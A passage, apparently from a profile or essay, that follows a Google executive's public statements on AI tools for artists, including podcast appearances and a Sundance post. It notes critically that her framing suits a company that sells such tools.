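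She signed the post as Vice President, Envisioning Studio, Technology & Society, her most recent title on record. She also appeared on two podcasts that month. According to Audible's summary of the first, she and the musician and filmmaker Will Hatcher discussed Flow and Music Sandbox, Google's AI tool for musicians. Hatcher argued that his "studio in a backpack" lets him compete on more equal terms and that AI expands imagination without replacing it. On the second, according to Audible, she and the filmmaker Dave Clark talked about how Google develops such tools with artists.

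In her TWIML AI interview, Lane treated the question of whether AI would complement artists or replace them as open. By January 2026 she was writing that tools "do nothing on their own" and need human imagination to give them a purpose. She may have come to believe this through years of working with artists, but a company selling such tools would also like artists to believe it. The Sundance post doesn't address the possibility that a studio might use the same tools to hire fewer artists.
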